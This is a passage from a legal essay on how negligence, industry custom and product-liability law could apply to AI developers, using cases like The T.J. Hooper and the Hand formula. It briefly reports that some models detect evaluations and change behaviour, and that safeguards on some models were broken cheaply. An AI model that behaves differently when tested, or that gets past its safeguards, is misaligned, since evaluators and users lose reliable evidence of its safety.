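| Published description of intended model behaviour | 2 of 9 | Only Anthropic and OpenAI had one |
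| Published whistleblower policy | 2 of 9 | Only Anthropic and OpenAI had one |
| Controlled trials of how much the flagship model helps people cause harm | 0 of 9 | No company ran them |

A developer's lawyer could challenge these figures on several grounds. The institute relies mainly on what companies disclose, and acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little about them. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that let customers download models and add their own safeguards. These objections apply more to the grades than to the counts, since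 anyone can check whether a company has published a policy.

The evidence for a shared custom of testing before release is strongest for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three document their tests for dangerous capabilities and also test versions of their models trained to be helpful without refusing, which shows what a model can do once someone gets past its safeguards. The evidence for a custom across all nine companies is much weaker, because the reviewers found little or nothing to assess at four of them.

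A test can be common among developers and still work poorly. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that some models can now tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay some of their outside testers. Other companies disclose little about how free their testers are to publish. Only OpenAI explained how outside testing related to its internal use of a model, disclosing that the testing finished only after a period of broad use inside the company.

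Governments have begun to ask for earlier access. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, to allow time for capability assessments. The episode makes it harder to argue that holding back a model for outside testing is impractical, though a developer could fairly object that complying with a government's request isn't a custom.

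**System cards.** Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, such as tests of coding, but few report results on benchmarks for responsible AI. An expert could therefore testify that developers customarily publish test results, but would have trouble establishing a custom of publishing any particular safety result.

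None of the institute's 37 indicators specifically covers how a chatbot treats a user in crisis, and the institute acknowledges that its benchmarks miss some harms, including self-harm and AI-associated psychosis. Companies have taken different measures. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that can alert a parent if a teenager appears to be in acute distress. Two months later Character.AI stopped under-18s from holding open-ended conversations with its bots. In December 2025 Anthropic described how it detects signs of suicidal thoughts and directs users to helplines. A plaintiff would probably find it easier to prove a custom of offering helplines than one of alerting parents.

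**Incident disclosure.** The institute credits OpenAI with regularly publishing reports on malicious uses it has disrupted, but recommends that the company also commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Stanford HAI reports that the AI Incident Database, which outsiders maintain, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. Those records can help prove foreseeability, but they don't establish that developers customarily report their own failures.

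Some rankings measure how models behave, not what their developers do. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. A poor score might lead a plaintiff's expert to look for a missing precaution, but the expert would still have to find one. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, is closer to proof of custom because it proposes a minimum standard for safeguards made up entirely of defences that developers already use. Two of the four models FAR.AI tested withstood its attacks, while attackers could break the other two for under $300 each.

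### Promises as evidence

Promises and conduct are easiest to compare for safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined them later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the others. Six, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

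A plaintiff could therefore say that twelve of twenty companies publish a framework, that five of nine do, or that all three leading developers do. The last claim is the most persuasive against a company that competes with those three.

The frameworks vary greatly in content. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the twelve frameworks and found that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would score 54%, three times the median. The study scored only what companies had written, so a plaintiff would need other evidence to show that companies followed their frameworks.

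A company's failure to follow its own framework is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the company was negligent. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), New York's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. Otherwise companies would have a reason to set themselves lower standards. An AI developer could rely on this decision if it had promised an unusually demanding test and then skipped it. The defence would be much weaker if the developer's main rivals all ran the same test.

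Companies can also withdraw their promises. The institute's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Anthropic replaced a commitment to pause unilaterally with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors do. The reviewers concluded that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom. Negligence law's reliance on custom could make this worse, because if several companies relax a precaution, each can cite the others as proof that the lower standard is normal. The earlier pledges would still help a plaintiff show that the companies had once thought the precaution feasible.

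Standards written by public bodies are harder for companies to relax. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models should adopt a safety framework, report serious incidents and, in most cases, use outside evaluators. By that August, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code, xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had refused to sign. Mistral still had no published framework in June 2026, so a signature is weak evidence of what a company does. An American defendant could also argue that it signed only to satisfy European law.

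The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that such standards already have potential legal force, because courts can use them to decide what is reasonable. They are right that a standard need not be compulsory to count as evidence. But the NIST framework mostly describes how an organisation should identify and manage risks, and lets the organisation decide how much risk to accept. It contains nothing about checking doses that the methotrexate patient could use. The framework would help her more if the developer had no process for assessing medical risks at all. Kierans and colleagues want the next version to require developers to document their decisions to accept risks and the reasons for them, which would give plaintiffs more evidence.

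### A small trade that changes quickly

The survey covers only nine companies, so if one more published a safety framework, the share would rise from 56% to 67%. Some of these companies also release models that anyone can download, and they can argue that precautions designed for hosted chatbots don't suit those models. A court might accept that argument about monitoring conversations, which a developer can't do on someone else's computer, but not about testing before release.

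Practices also change between a model's release and a trial. OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, on 13 May 2024. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had published safety frameworks. Google DeepMind published one four days later, and the Seoul promises came the following week. Accurate expert testimony in 2027 that all leading developers publish frameworks would therefore not describe the custom at launch. The family could still use OpenAI's own framework and argue that the company should have kept up with new practices for as long as it offered the model.

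Companies' relative positions change quickly too. Between the institute's winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. An expert report therefore needs to date each practice it describes and any general claim that a company was "industry-leading".

### Whether antitrust law prevents shared standards

Developers could make their customs clearer by agreeing on common precautions, but they are competitors, and American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Joint safety standards are often lawful, although companies can abuse them. In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a standards meeting with new members to vote down a rival plastic product. The US Supreme Court refused to give them immunity from antitrust law.

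A safety motive doesn't excuse every agreement under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging shoddy work. The US government can also use antitrust law against an agreement to do too little. In 1969 it sued the major American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls.

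On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now makes xAI's Grok models. The subscribers allege that the company leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounts to an illegal agreement among competitors, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

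The suit challenges an alleged agreement to slow down, which would limit what customers can buy. An agreement to use the same test for dangerous medical advice would restrict competition much less, particularly if each company could still decide when to release its models. Some companies now favour pauses that depend on what competitors do, but these are riskier because they would require rivals to coordinate their output. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance on sharing test methods and incident reports would remove much of the uncertainty without protecting an agreement to hold back products.

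On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common risk limits, and Google and Meta did not sign. A plaintiff could cite the call as evidence that the ten companies thought outside testing worthwhile in November 2026. To prove a custom, she would also need to show how many of them were using outside testing when the developer released the model that injured her.

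## When following industry custom is itself negligent

If a developer proves that none of its rivals used a precaution that would have prevented the plaintiff's injury, modern courts treat that proof as evidence of reasonable care, which a jury can reject if the precaution was plainly worth taking. Some nineteenth-century courts would have treated the same proof as a complete defense.

### From a complete defence to a piece of evidence

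In *Titus v. Bradford* (1890), Pennsylvania's highest court reversed a trial judgment against a narrow-gauge railroad because the railroad had followed industry custom. It regularly carried standard-gauge car bodies on its own smaller trucks. Where a body didn't fit, workers propped it on hardwood blocks fastened with telegraph wire. A brakeman died in an accident involving one of these cars. Justice Mitchell, writing for the court, called the ordinary usage of a business the "unbending test of negligence". At least two other narrow-gauge lines carried cars the same way, and in his view even proof that the method was dangerous would not have made it negligent.

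Mitchell feared that juries would otherwise "dictate the customs or control the business of the community". AI developers could reasonably make the same complaint, since jurors with no training in machine learning are poorly placed to design a safety test. But his rule lets a trade set its own legal standard, however low. Under it, the methotrexate patient would lose if the developer showed that no competitor checked doses against a drug reference.

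The US Supreme Court took a different view thirteen years later, in *Texas and Pacific Railway Company v. Behymer* (1903). A conductor had ordered Behymer, a brakeman with three months' experience, onto the icy roofs of some freight cars to release the brakes. The engine picked up the cars and stopped suddenly. The jerk threw him off balance, his trousers caught on a projecting nail, and he fell between the cars. The railroad wanted the jury to decide only whether the crew had handled the train in the usual way. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes thought the trial judge was right to refuse. Usual practice may be evidence, he wrote, but "what ought to be done is fixed by a standard of reasonable prudence".

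Holmes accepted that freight trains jerk and that nobody can ordinarily complain about it. But this crew knew that a man was standing on ice above them, and they could have stopped gently. An AI developer could likewise be found negligent for a practice that is harmless for most users. Chatbots commonly play along with dark fiction, but that custom is a poor excuse if the developer's filters have identified the user as a suicidal 14-year-old.

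### Two tugs without working radios

In March 1928 the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* sailed north from Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. The weather was fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, a place of shelter, around midnight on 8 March. By noon the next day both were in a gale off New Jersey. The last barge in each tow began to leak, and both barges sank on 10 March after the tugs rescued their crews. The owners of the barges and of the coal sued.

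Four other tugs with similar tows had left the same afternoon, and all four sheltered at the breakwater. Three of their captains testified that they had heard radio forecasts of strengthening easterly winds, which a government station at Arlington broadcast twice a day. The *Hooper* and the *Montrose* carried radios too, but the sets belonged to the captains, one was home-made, and neither worked properly. The captain of the *Montrose* admitted that he would certainly have sheltered if he had heard the forecasts, which was strong evidence of factual cause.

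The trial and appeal judges agreed that the tugs were at fault but disagreed about whether tugs customarily carried radios. In *New England Coal & Coke Co. v. Northern Barge Corp.*, Judge Coxe relied on a captain's estimate that 90% of coastwise tugs had radios. He found their use so extensive as "to amount almost to a universal practice", so the tug owner had fallen below the standard of its own trade. On appeal, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand thought it unfair to say that tug companies had a general custom of supplying radios, because only one line did so.

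Judge Coxe counted tugs that had a radio on board, including sets that captains had bought themselves, while Judge Hand counted owners who supplied one. The same ambiguity about whose practice counts could arise with AI. If most pharmacies add their own dose checks to the models they license, a court using Coxe's method would find a custom of checking doses, while a court using Hand's would find that developers have no such custom and leave the checks to their customers.

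Hand then considered whether the lack of a custom excused the tug owner. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful new device. Courts therefore decide what care is required, and he held that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A suitable radio cost little and was reasonably reliable. It also gave captains warning of dangers they could not otherwise discover, and tugs pulling half a mile of heavy barges needed that warning more than sturdier ships did.

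Hand's sentence about universal disregard is famous, but he did not need it to decide the case. He also said there was no custom at all, because some tugs had radios and others did not. He reasoned that when some people in a trade have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they "were right, and the others too slack". This narrower point will probably matter more to AI developers, because their practices often differ, for example in how they protect teenagers. A plaintiff will seldom have to prove that the whole industry was careless if she can point to a competitor that took an affordable precaution.

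### What a jury can do with a custom

Section 13 of the Third Restatement largely follows Holmes and Hand. Compliance with custom is evidence of reasonable care but "does not preclude a finding of negligence", as quoted in H2O's *Medical Malpractice and Proof of Negligence*. Departing from custom in a way that increases risk is evidence of carelessness, but it is not conclusive either. New Mexico's standard jury instruction, published by NMOneSource, treats compliance the same way.

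Evidence of custom can still help a defendant. In 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court considered a case in which a foul ball hit a visiting baseball player in a school's dugout. It held that the trial judge was wrong to keep the school's evidence of custom from the jury. A developer can therefore expect to tell jurors what its rivals did, even if the plaintiff says they were all careless.

In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), the case about the shattered shower door, Judge Fuchsberg explained why custom tends to be persuasive. It reflects the experience and judgement of many, shows that a precaution is practical, and gives others in the trade a chance to learn of the precaution. The argument from experience is weak in a trade as small and new as AI development. The argument from practicality is much stronger, even if only one rival has adopted the safeguard.

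Fuchsberg also warned that customs "run the gamut of merit like everything else", so jurors must first decide whether the custom itself is reasonable. He approved the trial judge's instruction that another landlord's better or safer practice did not by itself establish a standard. A plaintiff who points to a more careful rival must still show that the rival's precaution was worth its cost.

### The Hand formula

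Kierans and colleagues explain the tugboat decision as a comparison between the price of a radio and the value of the lost cargo, which leaves out probability. Almost any device costs less than a bargeload of coal, but it is worth buying only if the danger is likely enough and the device would help. Hand himself said March gales were not unusual on that stretch of coast.

Judge Learned Hand put probability into a formula in 1947, in a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* was moored at a crowded Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Men from a tug called the *Carroll* adjusted the barge's mooring lines while moving other barges, and the lines soon gave way. The *Anna C* drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs with pumps were close enough to save it, but nobody knew it was leaking. The bargee, whose job was to look after it,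 had been away for 21 hours. The barge sank, and the court had to decide whether its owner's carelessness should reduce the owner's compensation.

Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), wrote that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

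B < P × L

The values depend on time and place, since a storm or a busy harbour increases the danger. The burden includes the bargee's confinement as well as his wages, and Hand noted that the barge "must not be the bargee's prison". He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse. He left open whether a bargee had to be aboard at night, and suggested that custom might settle that question.

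His formula should compare the burden with only the part of the expected harm that the precaution would prevent. P × L is the whole expected harm, and few precautions prevent all of it.

Suppose a developer's chatbot has no system for detecting users in crisis. Without one, the expected harm is $240 million a year, from 20 serious injuries at $12 million each. A detection system would cost $40 million a year, including the value of the service users lose when it interrupts harmless conversations.

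| Share of injuries prevented | Injuries prevented each year | Value of harm prevented | Is it careless to omit the $40 million system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 6 | $72 million | Yes |
| About 17% | 3.3 | $40 million | Break-even |
| 10% | 2 | $24 million | No |

The system is worth its cost if it prevents more than about 17% of the injuries ($40 million divided by $240 million), whatever other developers do. A developer is therefore careless to omit a system that prevents 30% of them, even if no rival has one. Omitting it is reasonable if it prevents only 10%, even if every rival has one, although the developer would have to explain to a jury why its competitors pay for it.

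The plaintiff can also propose a cheaper precaution, such as displaying a helpline number. Suppose this costs $5 million a year and prevents 5% of the injuries, which is one injury, or $12 million of harm. A developer that does nothing is then careless even if the full system would prevent only 10%. A developer that already displays the number needs to compare only the additional costs and benefits of the full system. If the full system would prevent 30% of the injuries, it is still worth adding, because it prevents another $60 million of harm for another $35 million. If it would prevent only 10%, it is not worth adding, because the additional harm prevented is only $12 million.

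Few juries apply this formula. Judges usually instruct them to consider what a reasonable person would have done, and jurors may dislike a company that put a price on its users' lives. The formula is more useful to judges reviewing a verdict and to safety teams deciding what to build.

### The numbers that are hardest to know

The result in the example depends on whether the system prevents 10% or 30% of the injuries, which is probably the hardest number to find. A user who sees a helpline message and survives might have survived anyway. The developer could withhold the system from some users and compare the two groups, but that would leave some people in danger. It could also compare injuries before and after launch, but it has probably changed the model in the meantime.

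The calculation also requires an estimate of the number of injuries. Developers see conversations, but they usually learn of a death only if a family or a journalist tells them. Some users who harm themselves after talking to a chatbot would have done so without it. The system might save some of those people too, but a court may refuse to count them if the developer had no duty to rescue people from dangers it did not create. If the right figure is 10 injuries a year instead of 20, the break-even share doubles to about 33%, so a system that prevents 30% of injuries costs more than it saves.

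False alarms make the burden hard to estimate. Suppose 100 of a million users are in serious danger, and a detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would produce almost 10,000 false alarms, or about 111 for each person correctly flagged. This might be tolerable if the chatbot only displays a phone number, but not if it alerts the police. Users who find comfort in frank conversation may also be worse off. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to the alternatives partly because it is more sensitive to the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. Those benefits belong in the calculation, but a developer has an incentive to overstate them.

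For catastrophes, the main difficulty is estimating the probability. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, a precaution that eliminates the risk is worth up to $10 million a year. If the chance is one in a million, the same precaution is worth at most $100,000 a year. Experts might defend either estimate, and there may be no past accidents to check the estimates against.

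Uncertainty usually hurts the plaintiff, who has the burden of proof, but it doesn't always justify doing nothing. Suppose the developer thinks the $40 million system is equally likely to prevent 10% or 30% of injuries. On average it would prevent 20%, or $48 million of harm, so the developer should install it based on what it knows. A pilot study would be worth up to $8 million, because there is an even chance that the system would prevent only 10% of injuries, and the pilot could then avoid a $16 million loss. A plaintiff could therefore argue that failing to run a $1 million pilot was careless in itself, though she would still have to show that the pilot would have led to a precaution that prevented her injury.

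### Who bears the harm

When these numbers are so uncertain, a judge or jury may prefer to rely on what experienced companies do. The law professor Richard Epstein, in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992), argued for giving custom much more weight between parties who deal with each other by agreement than between strangers. William Landes and Richard Posner had made a similar distinction in *The Economic Structure of Tort Law* (1987). If customers can bargain over safety, a company that omits a worthwhile precaution should lose business to one that takes it, so the customs that survive should roughly balance the cost of precautions against the harm they prevent. Strangers can't bargain with the company, so it can save money by omitting a precaution and leave them to suffer the injuries.

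Bederman (2012) reaches a similar conclusion in *Torts*. Torts are wrongs without consent, and the people involved usually don't belong to a common community, so they share few values that a custom could express.

The leading cases don't closely follow the economic theory. The barge owner in *The T.J. Hooper* had a towing contract with the tugs, and the brakemen in *Titus* and *Behymer* worked for the railroads. Under the theory, Hand should have been slower to hold the tug owner liable, since a barge company that wanted radios could have insisted on them. The theory is more useful as advice about how far to trust a custom than as a description of what courts have done.

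A hospital chain that negotiates with a developer for months will probably get the precautions it is willing to pay for, so customs in that market are some evidence of what hospitals need. They are weaker evidence of what patients need, because patients like the one in the methotrexate case never deal with the developer. A subscriber could switch to another chatbot, but she can't see how either company tests its models, and a 14-year-old using a free app has little bargaining power. A jury has least reason to defer to industry custom when the victim is a complete stranger to the developer, like a mother killed by her delusional son.

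Deference to custom also affects which precautions companies invent. Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein argued in *Torts and Innovation* (2008) that it penalises innovators and protects companies that copy conventional technology. Suppose every developer ends a conversation when a user mentions suicide, except one company whose chatbot keeps talking and gradually brings in a human counsellor, because the company has evidence that more people survive this way. If a user dies during such a conversation, the family's lawyer will say that the company abandoned the industry's standard precaution, whereas a company that had ended the conversation could have readily defended itself by pointing to the custom.

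*The T.J. Hooper* reduces this problem, because companies that keep following an outdated practice can also lose in court. Kenneth Abraham's *Custom, Noncustomary Practice, and Negligence* (2009) discusses the evidence that makes this possible, which is evidence of safer methods that have not become customary. But Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, writes that a reasonable AI engineer would not be expected to use cutting-edge research, especially if it is not yet well established in practice. Radio was well established by 1928, and Coxe noted that people in almost every field were already using it.

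### Whether developers should get the deference that doctors have had

Medicine has long been the main exception to Hand's rule. A doctor who follows the customs of the profession has traditionally met the standard of care, and a patient usually needs an expert to testify that the doctor departed from those customs. Lawyers have had similar protection.

Choi thinks a customary standard arguably fits AI developers better than ordinary reasonableness. Courts use it in fields where experts strongly disagree, and a practitioner who follows a respectable minority school satisfies it even if the rest of the field objects. AI practices are still changing quickly, and NIST concedes in its framework that there is no consensus on how to measure AI risks reliably. Choi would therefore leave room for different approaches instead of asking juries to pick one.

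Choi denies that this would amount to self-regulation. Experts would have to testify in court about the industry's customs, which would make those customs more public. Courts could also hold developers liable for obviously unacceptable practices without expert evidence. He suggests compiling a list of such practices, as the Federal Trade Commission and the Center for Internet Security have begun to do for cybersecurity.

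Chinmayi Sharma goes further in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*. She wants AI engineering to become a licensed profession that sets its own technical standards and polices its members, so that engineers could resist employers who wanted to cut corners. Engineers would also face malpractice liability. At present they are ordinary employees, and their employers are liable for their carelessness at work.

Professional status could also expose developers to claims they now escape. Choi points out that the rule against recovering purely financial losses does not apply to professional malpractice. A business that lost money because of a carelessly built model might then have a claim. The customer defrauded by an AI sales agent would probably still have difficulty recovering the loss, like the lender in *Ultramares*, because professionals mostly owe these duties to their clients.

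Choi himself gives one of the good reasons to refuse developers this deference. He observes that commercial AI systems use fairly similar methods and that few people build them, so broad agreement on good practice may emerge. If it does, courts will no longer need a special standard designed for a divided field.

The comparison with doctors is also weak. Medical customs come from a licensed profession whose members owe duties to their patients, while AI customs come from a few competing companies, several of which have weakened their safety pledges. Doctors' mistakes mostly injure their own patients, but a model can injure people who have never used it. The licences and professional duties Sharma proposes would answer part of this objection, but they would have to exist before courts deferred to the profession's customs. Otherwise, a company's evidence about its own industry might go unanswered,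 as it did in *Walters v. OpenAI*.

Even doctors have sometimes been found negligent despite following custom. Barbara Helling first saw her ophthalmologists in 1959, but they did not test her for glaucoma until 1968, when she was 32 and had lost most of her field of vision. Experts on both sides agreed that the profession did not require routine tests for patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 had the disease. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington's highest court nonetheless held that the doctors were negligent as a matter of law. Justice Hunter's opinion quoted Holmes and Hand and emphasised that the pressure test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive.

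The court never estimated what testing everyone would cost. Doctors would have to test about 25,000 younger patients to find one case. If preventing that patient's loss of sight were worth, say, $1 million, the test would be justified only if it cost less than $40 a patient, including following up false alarms. Hunter reasoned instead that the one patient was entitled to the same protection as people over 40. Applied to AI, that reasoning would require developers to adopt any harmless check that is cheap per use, however rare the danger, even if running it billions of times was very expensive. Justice Robert Utter agreed with the result but admitted that liability on these facts "approaches that of strict liability".

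Washington's legislature soon passed a statute intended to restore the professional standard. In *Gates v. Jensen* (1979), another case about an undiagnosed eye condition, the state's highest court held that the *Helling* rule still applied despite the statute. Few courts elsewhere have followed *Helling* in taking the decision away from the jury.

The American Law Institute has since moved towards a more moderate version of the same idea. Section 5 of its Restatement of medical malpractice, completed in 2024, adopts a "reasonable physician" standard. According to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*, customary practice informs that standard but does not determine it. In English law, too, judges have been able to reject a body of medical opinion that does not withstand logical analysis since *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997).

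Many states still judge doctors by professional custom, but anyone proposing that standard for AI developers must now explain why developers deserve more deference than the institute recommends for surgeons. Under the new medical standard, the methotrexate patient's expert could concede that no developer checks doses and still tell the jury that a reasonable one would. Under Choi's proposal, the patient would have to persuade the court that failing to check was obviously unacceptable.

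## How product liability and strict liability treat the same questions

A plaintiff who doubts she can prove carelessness can claim instead, or as well, that the model was a defective product. She first has to persuade the court that a model is a product. Judge Conway accepted this only in part in *Garcia*, and a federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would settle the question by statute. Foreseeability and custom still matter, in a different form, because the court has to decide which dangers count and what a safer product would have looked like.

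### Two tests for a defective design

Some product claims concern a manufacturing defect, a flaw in one unit that others of the same design don't have, such as the bad wheel on MacPherson's Buick. Copies of an AI model are identical, so claims against AI developers are usually about design or missing warnings.

California's tests for design defects come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978). Ray Barker was lifting lumber on sloping ground with a loader that had no outriggers to steady it. The load shifted, he jumped from the loader, and a piece of falling lumber hit him. The California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff could prove a design defect in either of two ways.

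Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the jury weighs the design's dangers against its benefits and considers what a safer design would have cost. The risk-utility test resembles the Hand formula, but in California the plaintiff only has to show that the design caused her injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

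Plaintiffs like the consumer-expectations test because they don't have to pay an engineer to design a better product. But in *Soule v. General Motors Corp.* (1994), the same court limited it to cases where everyday experience gives people a sense of how safe the product should be. Jurors don't need an expert to tell them that a chatbot shouldn't urge a 14-year-old to kill himself, though they may not have a clear idea of how often a chatbot gets drug doses wrong. A court might therefore require the methotrexate patient to use the risk-utility test.

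The Third Restatement's volume on product liability, published in 1998, requires most plaintiffs to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks. Texas has a similar requirement by statute. The Florida Supreme Court rejected the Restatement's requirement in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corp.* (2015) and kept the consumer-expectations test.

The methotrexate patient could propose a retrained model as her alternative, but her expert would have to show that retraining fixed the dosing error without making other answers worse. It would be easier to show that a drug-reference check works, because the expert could add one to the existing model and ask the patient's question again. The alternative must also be safer overall. A model that refused every question about medicines would not have given her the wrong dose, but other patients might have guessed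 their doses without it.

States also disagree about whether juries may judge a design in hindsight. In *Barker*, the court let juries use hindsight to find a design defective for "excessive preventable danger". The Restatement counts only foreseeable risks, which makes a design claim much like a negligence claim.

| Claim | Where foreseeability matters | What custom can help to show |
|---|---|---|
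| Negligence | Whether a reasonable developer would have anticipated the harm | Whether the developer took reasonable care |
| Design defect: consumer expectations | Whether the plaintiff used the product in a foreseeable way | How much safety users have come to expect |
| Design defect: risk-utility | Whether the use was foreseeable and, in many states, the risk too | Whether a safer design was practical |
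| Failure to warn | Whether the danger was known or knowable | Which warnings are practical |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | Whether a serious risk remains foreseeable despite reasonable care | Whether the activity is in common use |

### Custom and the state of the art

William Kim's pickup ran off a mountain road in 2010. He argued that the truck was defective because electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids, was not standard equipment. Toyota told the jury that no rival pickup had it as standard, and won. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018), the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict but limited the use of such evidence. A manufacturer can't cite its rivals' practice to show that it was careful, because care is no defence to strict liability. But it can cite that practice to help the jury judge the design, for example by showing that a safety feature made trucks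 less useful in other ways.

A developer could therefore tell a California jury that its rivals had tried dosing checks and dropped them because the checks blocked too many correct answers. If the rivals had never considered such checks, their failure to install them would be weak evidence about whether the checks were worth having.

Industry custom also differs from what firms could have done. The leading case on that distinction is *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980). In May 1973 Samuel Bailey's boat hit a partly submerged tree stump and threw him into the water. The motor kept running, the boat circled back, and its propeller killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor if the driver falls out. But Boatland had sold the boat in 1971, and the inventor of one such switch testified that he began work on it in November 1972.

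The jury found for Boatland, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The court distinguished custom from the state of the art for a product, meaning "the technological environment at the time of its manufacture", which includes scientific knowledge, cost and practicality. A boat was not defective for lacking a kill switch if nobody could have fitted one in 1971.

The facts were less clear than the rule. The switch was only a cord connecting the driver to a device on the ignition key, and its inventor said it had required no technical breakthrough. Justice Campbell dissented, partly because he thought Boatland's evidence was really evidence of custom. AI developers will have the same argument with plaintiffs, since many safeguards are new combinations of familiar parts. A developer might say that nobody sold a crisis detector for chatbots when it released its model, and the plaintiff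 could answer that engineers had been training software to classify text for decades. The developer would have a better defence if preventing the injury had required detecting a hidden goal inside the model and no known method could do that.

### Warnings and foreseeable misuse

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger that users would not recognise. A notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" is probably not enough if the developer knows that the chatbot confuses weekly with daily doses. Even a precise warning may not protect a developer from liability if it could reasonably have removed the danger, because under the Restatement warnings are not a substitute for safer design.

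If a pharmacy runs the chatbot, the developer may argue that it warned the pharmacy. In *Webb v. Special Electric Co.* (2016), the California Supreme Court accepted that a supplier can sometimes rely on a knowledgeable customer to pass on a warning, but the supplier must show that it actually and reasonably relied on the customer. The supplier in that case, an asbestos broker, lost because it hadn't shown this. A developer would have a good argument if it had described the dosing error to the pharmacy in writing and the pharmacy had agreed to have pharmacists check the answers.

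Manufacturers must also design for misuse they can reasonably foresee. Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed how fast a user was moving, led to two rulings on this duty. *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) arose from a 2017 crash in Wisconsin, in which three young men died when their car left the road at about 113 mph and hit a tree. One of them had opened the filter shortly before the crash. Their parents alleged that many users believed Snapchat would reward them for exceeding 100 mph, and that Snap knew of the danger from news reports, a petition, earlier crashes and another lawsuit.

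The trial judge had dismissed the claim under Section 230. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit reversed, reasoning that Snap could have designed a safer app without changing anything its users posted. The ruling didn't decide whether the filter was defective or had caused the crash. Snap withdrew the filter the following month.

In *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022), a driver who was allegedly using Snapchat's speed filter at more than 100 mph hit the car of a stranger, Wentworth Maynard, and severely injured him. Georgia's highest court held that a manufacturer's duty to reduce foreseeable risks does not disappear because a third party deliberately misused the product. It left the question of proximate cause to the lower court. The same rule could help a person injured by someone else's use of a chatbot if she can identify a design feature that made the misuse more likely or more dangerous.

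### Recent verdicts on Autopilot and social media

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the closest verdict involving an automated system. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. While he was bending to look for a phone he had dropped, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them watching the road. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the cruise control by pressing the accelerator.

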